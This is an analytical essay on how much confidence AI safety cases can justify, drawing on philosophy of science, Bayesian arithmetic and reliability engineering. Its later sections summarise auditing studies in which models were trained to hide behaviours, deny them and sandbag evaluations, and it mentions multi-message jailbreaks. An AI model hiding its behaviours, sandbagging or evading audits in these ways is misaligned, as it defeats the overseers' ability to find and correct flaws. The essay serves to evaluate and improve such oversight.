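- **The doubt is correct but minor.** The team can accept it as a residual doubt, with a written justification that considers both how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do.

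When a doubt is correct, the claim usually lacks support but may still be true, as with the claim about the customer-service model, which the company had tested only in English.

The keypad team would therefore get no credit for removing four of the six doubts (4|6). Its claim would stay unsupported until the team tried the keypad with typical users in typical conditions, or explained why the two remaining doubts were tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same rule to AI models, and adds that developers need a quick way to investigate doubts that surface after release, starting with the most significant.

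*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates residual doubt with a system that can tolerate two faults during a mission. Its designers have good evidence that two is enough, but three faults could still occur. They should estimate how likely that is and what would happen, then either redesign the system or accept the risk in writing. If they accept the risk, the method's logical check treats the doubt as if it were false, and the top claim can count as supported. A reader who sees only that the case passed the check will not know how much risk the designers accepted.

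### Can a justification be indefeasible?

The goal is indefeasible justification. Bloomfield and Rushby also use it to decide when to stop, so they consider a safety case finished when its developers are confident that no credible doubt remains.

"Indefeasible" can also be understood more strictly, to mean that no fact, known or unknown, would overturn the justification. If a model is unsafe, some fact about it would overturn its safety case, so a case that was indefeasible in this sense would guarantee that the model is safe. But nobody could recognize such a case without already knowing that the model is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's definition avoids this problem because it requires only confidence. Yet they also write that a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and such doubts are always possible for a general-purpose AI model. Bloomfield and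 colleagues concede that even an indefeasible case may deserve less than full confidence, because it may rest on a hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

The developer, who wants to release the system, is the first to decide whether a doubt is credible. The software that supports Assurance 2.0 treats every step as sound until someone objects, so a hurried review can leave the same record as a careful one that found nothing. Outside evaluators can add their own doubts, and Bloomfield and Rushby want them to finish with a written statement of how they understood the system and why they approved or rejected it. *Defeater Cards* would require anyone who dismisses a doubt to record the reason and the assumptions behind it, so that others can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

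These measures make a bad dismissal easier to spot, but somebody with the power to stop the release still has to look. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max do not discredit the way regulators certify aircraft, because Boeing was not following established safety requirements and the regulator's oversight was weak and "possibly captured". They conclude that the methods work only within a genuine safety culture. They may well be right, but this seriously limits a safety case meant to reassure people who do not already trust the developer.

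In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that to show the list of defeaters is complete, the developer should provide evidence that it diligently performed a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They compare defeaters in an argument to hazards in a machine, which engineers look for systematically, for example by going through a design part by part and asking how each could fail.

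This evidence shows that the search was good, but it supports the claim that the list is complete only if such searches usually find everything important. Aircraft engineers, like lift engineers, can check this against a long record of accidents, which AI developers cannot do. They also lack a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the essence of justified confidence. That paper is mainly about conventional systems, but in the 2022 report Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it may be infeasible to discover after the fact why a system built with machine learning should be safe, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply reasons.

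Some doubts are also hard to find because they concern assumptions nobody has stated. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for things people take for granted without noticing. A step-by-step review of the written argument can easily miss these.

A second search for doubts by people who did not write the case helps with this, because they may take different things for granted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a search, in which six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns. Two of them later took one branch of the argument each, listed doubts about every element in it, and criticized each other's work. The team also worked out its own account of how the model could cause severe harm, to compare with the developer's,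 and wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion. It found significant doubts that the published case had left unanswered, which is evidence that a developer's own list of doubts can't be relied on.

Independent searches could also give a rough estimate of how many doubts everyone has missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts and another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's doubts. If it was equally good at finding all doubts, its 20 are two thirds of the total, so there are about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because doubts that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too. Doubts that neither team is able to find do not affect the estimate.

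The remaining part of the reply is to write down residual doubts, which is honest and useful but only deals with doubts that somebody has already found. Together, these replies justify considerable confidence in a well-understood machine in a mature industry. For a new AI model, they can show that competent people looked hard and dealt openly with what they found. How much that should raise confidence depends on how likely the search was to find a real flaw. "Indefeasible" is better understood here as a standard for how thoroughly to search for doubts than as a description of any finished case.

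### Searching for doubts with language models

Listing doubts takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined whether the OpenAI model understood the notation and concepts of eliminative argumentation. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) then ran what they believed was the first test on real safety cases.

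They instructed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, with no examples and no other information about the system. One case concerned the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, from damage by its own beams. It had 61 claims, for which human analysts had listed 103 defeaters. The other was part of a case about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to finish its mission, with six claims and 20 defeaters. Two researchers independently compared the model's answers with the analysts' lists and agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

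In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 altogether, fewer than 15%. When the researchers kept asking for more defeaters about the drone, the model gave five reasonable ones that the analysts had not thought of. One was that the drone might use extra power to dodge outside interference, such as bird attacks, which are a real danger.

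The doubts the model missed are more informative than its average performance. It had trouble with doubts about unstated assumptions. For example, one claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but the model did not raise that doubt. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so a current one might well have raised it, and the percentages are weak evidence of what is possible now.

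Even with a better model, the measurement would overlook some doubts. Gohar and Lutz scored the model against lists written by human analysts, so a doubt that both the analysts and the model missed could not affect the result. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the model was as thorough as the analysts. Gohar and Lutz also mention that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budget constraints, but they do not report how many useless suggestions an analyst would have to read to find the good ones.

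Researchers have since begun to study how to sort the output. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check the defeaters that language models write. It cites a 2025 comparison that found the models' work on assurance cases "relatively good" but not good enough to certify mission-critical systems without human intervention.

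A language model could still be an inexpensive way to look for more doubts, since a reviewer can check each one it raises without trusting the model. The reviewer can rely much less on its failure to raise a doubt, because the model may share the blind spots of the people whose writing it learned from. If the safety case is about that same model, it might also have a motive to leave something out.

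Barrett and colleagues raise a different concern, that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when no human properly understands them, especially when people have to decide quickly. They want the person who approves a model to show that they understand the case, and they treat that person's unease as one way to discover defeaters. Assurance 2.0 already allows for this, because a doubt as vague as "something seems wrong" is enough to block the top claim until somebody investigates.

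## What a claim gains by surviving attempts to refute it

If people search for doubts about an argument and find none, the argument may be sound, or they may not be very good at searching. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much such a result supports a claim, because scientific theories, like safety claims, can be refuted but not verified.

### Corroboration as a report on the past

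Karl Popper thought people should ask which tests a theory has withstood, not how probable it is. In *Corroboration, or How a Theory Stands Up to Tests*, the final chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he called a theory corroborated as long as it stands up to severe tests. Being unrefuted so far is not enough, because anyone can make up any number of theories that fit all the existing observations.

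The severity of the tests matters more than their number. Popper considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge on an electron better corroborated than "all crows are black", even though people have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge. His reason was that an experiment has many more chances to refute such a precise claim. He also thought that repeating the same kind of test soon adds very little, while a test in a new area can add a lot. By this standard, a week of skilled hackers trying and failing to get malware out of a model corroborates its safety more than a million harmless conversations about recipes.

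A claim that is hard to refute cannot gain much corroboration. Popper's example was the palmist, whose predictions are so cautious that they almost have to come true. The claim that a model is safe "when people use it responsibly" has the same weakness, because the developer can call any harmful use irresponsible.

Popper also argued that corroboration is not a kind of probability. The claim that a model will never write malware is easier to refute than the claim that it will never write malware in Python, so it can earn more corroboration. But the broader claim can never be the more probable of the two, whatever the evidence, because the narrower one must be true whenever the broader one is. Someone who only wants a highly probable claim should therefore claim as little as possible. Developers may be tempted to do this by narrowing a safety claim until its truth would protect hardly anyone.

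In a 1972 addendum, Popper described a theory's degree of corroboration as a "brief report" on how the theory has stood up to tests and how severe those tests were. He held that nobody can justify believing that a theory is true, or even probably true, and that people can at most justify preferring it to its rivals.

### Salmon's objection

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to predict what it will do, but Popper wrote that corroboration "could not be used to predict future performance". The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that countless theories fit the same past observations and disagree about the future, so a person who needs a prediction needs a reason to choose one of them. Corroboration can be that reason only if past success is evidence of future success, and arguing from one to the other is the inductive reasoning that Popper thought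 science could do without.

The claim that an AI model behaves well has passed the same tests as the claim that it behaves well only while somebody is testing it, but the two claims lead to very different predictions about what will happen after release.

Popper replied that people should not rely on any theory, since nobody can show that a theory is true. But they still have to act, and every action presupposes some expectations about the world. He therefore thought it rational to act on the best-tested theory, because he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answered that a believer in fortune cookies could say the same, because if no method has rational support as a guide to the future, no method is more rational than consulting fortune cookies.

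Popper tried again, arguing that a rational person wants a plan to survive criticism and that critics will use the best-tested theories. Salmon asked why they should use those theories in particular. Popper answered that people should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism, which assumes what Salmon was questioning. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, even Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos pleaded with him for "a whiff of 'inductivism'", meaning an assumption connecting a good record with the truth.

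Salmon seems right that a record of past tests is not enough by itself. Nobody has an argument that would persuade a determined sceptic that the past is a guide to the future, but engineers and regulators, like everyone else, assume that it is. They can then ask how good a guide a particular record is.

### When not acting is also an option

Popper's reply works best for somebody who has to choose between two theories. A driver who must cross a river by one of two bridges should take the one that has carried more lorries. But a driver who can stay at home also needs to know how likely the better bridge is to hold.

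John Watkins, who defended Popper against Salmon, answered that people always have to act, because inaction is itself a way of acting. This is true of AI models, since holding one back also has drawbacks, such as slower medical research. But Watkins was considering a choice between only two hypotheses with equal stakes, and the stakes in a release decision are usually very unequal. Suppose that releasing a safe model would do £1 million of good, releasing an unsafe one would do £50 million of harm, and holding the model back would do neither. Release is then worthwhile only if the model is at least 98% likely to be safe (50/51). Even if the model's safety is the best-tested theory so far, the developer can't tell from that whether the probability is that high.

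Popper's rule would also, oddly, favour release. No finite amount of testing could refute the rival claim that the model will cause severe harm at some point, so by Popper's standards that claim cannot be corroborated. The safety claim would be the better tested of the two after a single weak test. Popper could answer that the plan to release the model must survive criticism too, and critics would point out that the test was weak. That seems a good answer, but the critics then have to explain how likely the test was to reveal a danger.

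Salmon gives an example of such a decision. The scientists who built the first atomic pile, under a stand at the University of Chicago, had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or it would spread and engulf the city. They could have left the pile alone, so to justify starting it they needed grounds for expecting the reaction to stay under control. Relying on the best-tested theory available would not have been enough.

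### When passing a test counts as evidence

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) builds on Popper but thinks he never properly worked out what makes a test severe. She sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The claim must agree with the data, and it must be very probable that the claim would have done worse on the test if it were false. Mayo (2004) had put the same idea in terms of errors, saying that passing a test is a good indication that an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it.

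The second condition rules out much of what people offer as evidence. Mayo denies that a sincere attempt to refute a theory is enough, though Popper sometimes wrote as though it were. AISI similarly gives no weight to a red team's failure to find a problem without some reason to trust the search.

The condition also applies to how results are selected. Suppose an independent review has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in an unsound safety case, and the developer commissions five such reviews but publishes only one that found nothing. If the reviews are independent of one another, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will miss the flaw, so the published review is almost no evidence that the case is sound. A reader who does not know about the other four would take it for a moderately good test.

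Mayo mainly criticises the Bayes factor, a statistic that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One of her objections is that the two hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite factor. But it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, a test might show conclusively that a model refuses blunt requests for malware, but leave open whether it would write the same malware in ten innocent-looking pieces. A safety claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have revealed any important way in which the claim was false.

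Mayo distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one, and she does not usually assign probabilities to hypotheses. A developer who needs to know whether a model is 98% likely to be safe will want to assign one.

### The arithmetic of survival

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the result directly. Let *p* be the probability, before an attack, that a safety argument is sound. Let *d* be the chance that the attack would expose an unsound one. If the attack never condemns a sound argument by mistake, then the probability that an argument is sound after it has survived is:

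*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If 70 of 100 safety arguments are sound, *p* is 0.7. An attack with a *d* of 0.5 exposes half of the 30 unsound arguments and leaves 85 survivors, of which 70 (82%) are sound. If *d* is only 0.1, the attack exposes three unsound arguments, and 72% of the survivors are sound. If *d* is 0.9, it exposes 27, and 96% of the survivors are sound.

| Chance that the attack exposes an unsound argument (*d*) | Starting from *p* = 0.3 | Starting from *p* = 0.7 | Starting from *p* = 0.95 |
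|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 72% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 96% | 99% |

Surviving a weak attack therefore makes almost no difference, whatever the starting probability. Surviving a strong attack makes a big difference to an argument that started with a low probability, but that argument can still end up less trustworthy than one that started at 95% and survived a weak attack. A positive argument thus matters even to someone who trusts attacks most, because it determines the starting probability, *p*.

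In the earlier example, release was worthwhile only at 98% confidence. To reach that level, a developer who starts at 70% and assumes that any model with an unsound safety argument is unsafe would need the argument to survive an attack with a *d* of at least 0.953. The assumption is pessimistic, since a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is unsound.

Mayo's second condition requires *d* to be high, so she and the Bayesian agree on what makes survival valuable. They differ over *p*. A Bayesian has to choose a value for it, and two reasonable people may choose very different ones. Mayo avoids this problem, but she does not say how probable the claim is. Her complaint about selected results does not count against the formula if people apply it carefully. In the example of the five reviews, the evidence is that a developer with five chances got at least one clean review. The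 *d* for that evidence is 3%, so confidence rises only from 70% to 71%.

Surviving an attack is therefore a positive reason to believe that an argument is sound, and *d* determines how strong that reason is. But a developer cannot simply assert that *d* is high. Somebody has to estimate it, usually from how well similar attacks worked in the past, and Salmon said this kind of inductive step could not be avoided.

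### Reviewers who think alike

Running many attacks can partly make up for each one being weak. If a second team has an independent 50% chance of exposing any unsound argument that the first team missed, and it finds no flaw, confidence rises from 82% to 90%. The gain is smaller when the flaws that the first team missed are also hard for the second to find, as they often are.

Suppose that half of all unsound arguments contain a wrong number and the other half leave out a hazard. A typical team spots 90% of the wrong numbers and 10% of the missing hazards, so its average *d* is 0.5. Out of 30 unsound arguments, it will miss about 15, and nearly all of those will leave out a hazard. A second team with the same strengths will catch only about three of the 15, raising confidence from 82% to 85%. If the second team instead spots 90% of the missing hazards and 10% of the wrong numbers, its average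 *d* is still 0.5, but it will catch about 12 of the 15 and raise confidence to 96%. This fits Popper's view that a new kind of test adds more than another test of the old kind.

Language models used as reviewers may be especially prone to making the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did accurate models from different companies.

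*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and concluded that it is worrying. As models improve, people find their mistakes harder to notice and rely more on other models to check them, while those models become more likely to share the mistakes.

The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' errors on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about equally large, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

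A more recent experiment gives more support for using several models together. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because they missed different errors. Running the same model three times caught nothing new.

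Even so, the systems were far from independent. If the 11 systems that Litvak lists had missed errors independently, at their individual success rates, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of even one of the 100 errors getting past all of them, but seven did. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that the paper needed. In one paper, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. An incomplete list of hazards is also an omission, so AI reviewers may be weakest at finding the kind of flaw that matters most in a safety case.

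### Estimating the chance of finding a flaw

Litvak's method is also the most direct way to estimate *d*. An institute could make several copies of a safety case, delete a hazard from one, and replace the test results in another with those of an older model. It would leave some copies unchanged to see how often reviewers object to a sound argument. Reviewers would then judge the copies without knowing what had been changed, and the share of planted flaws they found would estimate *d*.

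How much a claim gains by surviving review depends heavily on the reviewer and the flaw. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found about 71% of 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of 180 planted in machine learning papers. Two reviewing models developed specially for machine learning found less than 3% in either field. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one error each, in a finding, a result or a conclusion, and the best system reported only 27% of them. Some errors appeared in that system's working notes but not in its final review. Any of these reviewers might report "no serious problems found". Starting from 70% confidence in a claim, that report would raise confidence to 71% if the reviewer detects 3% of flaws, 76% if it detects 27% and 92% if it detects 81%.

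A reviewer can look good or bad depending on how hard the planted flaws are to find. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and Litvak then made the errors subtler. Nobody knows which version was closer to the mistakes researchers really make. A safety institute would have the same problem. It could start by copying flaws already found in real safety cases, but it would still learn nothing about kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered.

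Researchers have also planted flaws in AI models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a particular country, and not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

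Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour by reading documents about it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the more effective training against confessing. The best method also varied by behaviour. An agent that chatted with the model found an undisclosed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while one that could also read transcripts from an automated auditing tool found it in only 37. For excessive deference to users, the transcripts raised the number of successes from 17 to 41.

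A single success rate for "auditing" would hide all this. Mayo makes a related point that a statistical test must perform well over many uses to be severe, but that this is not sufficient. The auditing method must also be one that would have found the flaw this particular model might have. The AuditBench rates may also overestimate *d*, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A real auditor who alleged ten flaws in every model would often be right, but would also allege flaws in every model that had none. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator would probably find more.

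*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also measured false accusations. In an exercise run by AISI and its partners, a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on certain tests. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

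The blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It caught Oak but put the chance that each honest model was sandbagging above 90%. It missed Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct example, and the team recognized it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one honest model but became less suspicious of Oak, so its final score was two out of five.

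These results show why false alarms belong in the calculation. If an attack condemns sound arguments with probability *f*, the formula becomes:

*p*(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

With a *p* of 0.7, a *d* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.3, survival raises confidence to 77%, compared with 82% when there are no false alarms. If *f* equals *d*, survival leaves confidence unchanged, and if *f* is larger, survival lowers it. This was the case in the first phase, when the team flagged all three honest models but only one of the two sandbaggers.

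This game doesn't support a general detection rate, because catching one sandbagger out of two is consistent with almost any value of *d*. Taylor and colleagues warn that they had too few models and only one blue team. The planted sandbagging may also have been harder to find than the accidental kind, because the red team built it to escape detection. Or it may have been easier, since a model that reasons about its situation could recognize the test and adapt. The game does show that a competent team with weeks of combined time can confidently approve the wrong model. Before the game, a developer might reasonably have assumed a much higher *d* for such a team.

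Larger exercises would narrow the range. If planted errors are independent, Litvak's 71 out of 100 puts the best system's detection rate between about 61% and 80% for errors of that kind. A similar exercise with 100 altered safety cases would take human experts a lot of time, but AI reviewers could do it cheaply, since GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. Checking the AI reviewers' comments would still take time. Each paper contained ten planted errors, and GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that didn't identify a planted error were mistaken.

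### Claims rewritten after an attack

When an attack succeeds, the developer usually revises the safety case, and the new version may fit everything the attackers found. Lakatos thought that scientists were right not to abandon a theory at the first contrary observation, because every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples". Scientists instead protect a theory's central ideas by changing the assumptions around them. According to LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience Overview and Transcript*, he distinguished good theories, which correctly predict surprising new facts such as the return of Halley's comet, from degenerating ones, which scientists only adjust to fit facts they already know.

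Suppose a company claims its model cannot help a novice break into a computer network, and outsiders then get the model to do so by spreading the request over several messages. The company could amend its claim to cover only novices who do not know this trick. The amended claim fits all the evidence, but it predicts nothing new and no longer covers many of the people who will use the model. Alternatively, the company could work out that its filter reads each message separately, repair it, and predict that the model will now resist every attack that spreads a request over several messages, including ones nobody has tried. If a skilled new red team tests that prediction and cannot refute it, the revised claim gains some support.

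Somebody who has already seen the results of a test can write a claim that was certain to fit them, even if it is false. For that claim, the old results have a *d* of zero, and passing them leaves its probability unchanged. The economist John Maynard Keynes would have objected that it makes no difference whether a claim comes before or after the evidence. In a passage that Popper quotes, he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The logical relation between the claim and the evidence is indeed the same either way, but the order affects whether the claim could have been written to fit the results.

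Popper's rule was that a theory cannot recover a good record after a well-tested refutation, although a related theory can earn its own. His example was Einstein's photons, which resemble the particles of light that Newton proposed. Similarly, earlier tests of a safety case count towards a revised version only if they could have refuted that version too. A reviewer should also ask how many versions there have been. If outsiders have refuted the last four, the fifth should have a lower *p* even before anyone tries to refute it, because its author has already been wrong four times about the same model.

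## How much confidence test results and arguments can give, in numbers

The formula for surviving an attack needs a starting probability that the safety argument is sound. A developer could try to get one from test results, the argument itself, or both.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, and its unknown chance of failing in any one trial is *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

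(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to reach 1 in 10,000.

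The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be less than 5%. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test. The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which is rarely true of tests of AI models.

Even if a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations is correct, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are wrong restaurant addresses, but not if they are working recipes for a nerve agent.

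### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would require three billion hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even one billion hours is about 115,000 years, and that 1,000 copies running at once would take more than a century to complete them.

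Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained how little a clean record predicts by itself. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for *t* hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. To be 99% confident about the next 1,000 hours, its developer would need 99,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the reliability people demand of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

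Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write the same program, in the hope that the versions will not fail together. If each of two versions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But checking by experiment that they are independent would take hundreds of millions of hours of testing, which the second version was supposed to make unnecessary.

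Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a chatbot set a target of less than one catastrophe in ten million years. By the rule of three, showing through testing that the chatbot meets this target with 95% confidence would take 30 million years of failure-free operation.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Airliners are very safe all the same, and regulators approve them after perhaps 1,000 test flights. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by what engineers already know about an aircraft before it flies. Let *c* be the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have one. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is then:

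*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

This never falls below *c*, however large *n* becomes. If engineers are 90% confident that an aircraft has no dangerous fault, they can be at least 90% confident that it will never fail dangerously in its working life.

That is too low for an industry that certifies many types of aircraft, since one type in ten would have a dangerous fault. A clean test record can raise the figure, but the size of the increase depends on *q*, which nobody knows. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo solved this by finding the value of *q* that gives the most pessimistic prediction for any given record. An engineer who uses that value cannot be too optimistic, provided that *c* is right. The method is called conservative Bayesian inference, and it makes a large difference to the odds:

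| Confidence before the test that there is no dangerous fault | Chance of surviving another run as long as the test | Chance of surviving a run nine times as long |
|---|---|---|
| None (every failure rate equally plausible) | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | at worst 83% | at worst 60% |
| 90% | at worst 97% | at worst 93% |

A thousand test flights are very few compared with the 150 million that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a dangerous failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Airlines also report incidents, and manufacturers fix the faults that investigators find.

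This method is harder to use for AI models. In the sense used here, a chatbot has a dangerous fault if any prompt would lead it to cause severe harm, and users have repeatedly found prompts that get around models' safeguards. It is hard to see how a developer could be 90% confident that no such prompt exists. An inability argument about a weak model is more promising, because no prompt can make a model use a skill it lacks. But an AI company may also give a new model to millions of people in its first week and replace it within months, so the early record does not come from a small trial, and much of it may not apply to the next model. Releasing models in stages would help keep the early trial small.

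### The chance that the argument is wrong

The value of *c* normally comes from a safety case, which may have a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate a risk, they are really calculating what the risk would be if their argument were sound. The full risk is:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

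Suppose that a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

This is about 1 in 91,000, or eleven times the stated figure. About 91% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the stated figure to one in a billion would only reduce the total to about 1 in 100,000. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would reduce it to about 1 in 167,000.

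To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often careful people make serious mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, though mostly in rounding and copying.

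Their closest parallel to an AI safety case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

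The argument turned out to be flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had not destroyed the Earth. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on a lucky planet would be left to consider the question. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original.

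A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and P(harm | flawed) may be very small. Ord and colleagues consider this term the hardest part of the formula to estimate. To estimate it, a reviewer of an AI safety case could ask how dangerous the model would seem without the case. Experience suggests a low figure for a model slightly better than one people have used for a year, but it provides much less evidence about a model far more capable than any before it.

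If the stated risk is moderate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, and it could be much higher.

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model of the particular situation, and the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory of nuclear reactions, but their model left out what would happen to one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons, and it was 15. An incomplete list of hazards in a safety case is also a flaw in the model.

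### Combining confidence in many claims

Most safety cases hold only if all their main claims are true. If a case has ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because the ten 5% chances of being false then add up, and 95% if the claims are either all true or all false.

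This calculation gives long arguments low confidence. With 64 independent claims at 99% each, confidence in the whole case is only just over half, and with 256 it is below 8%. This seems unfair to a thorough developer, who may have more claims only because they state assumptions that others leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a long argument made of small steps may deserve much more confidence in each step than a short argument that takes one large step. That is reasonable, but someone then has to judge how much more confidence each small step deserves.

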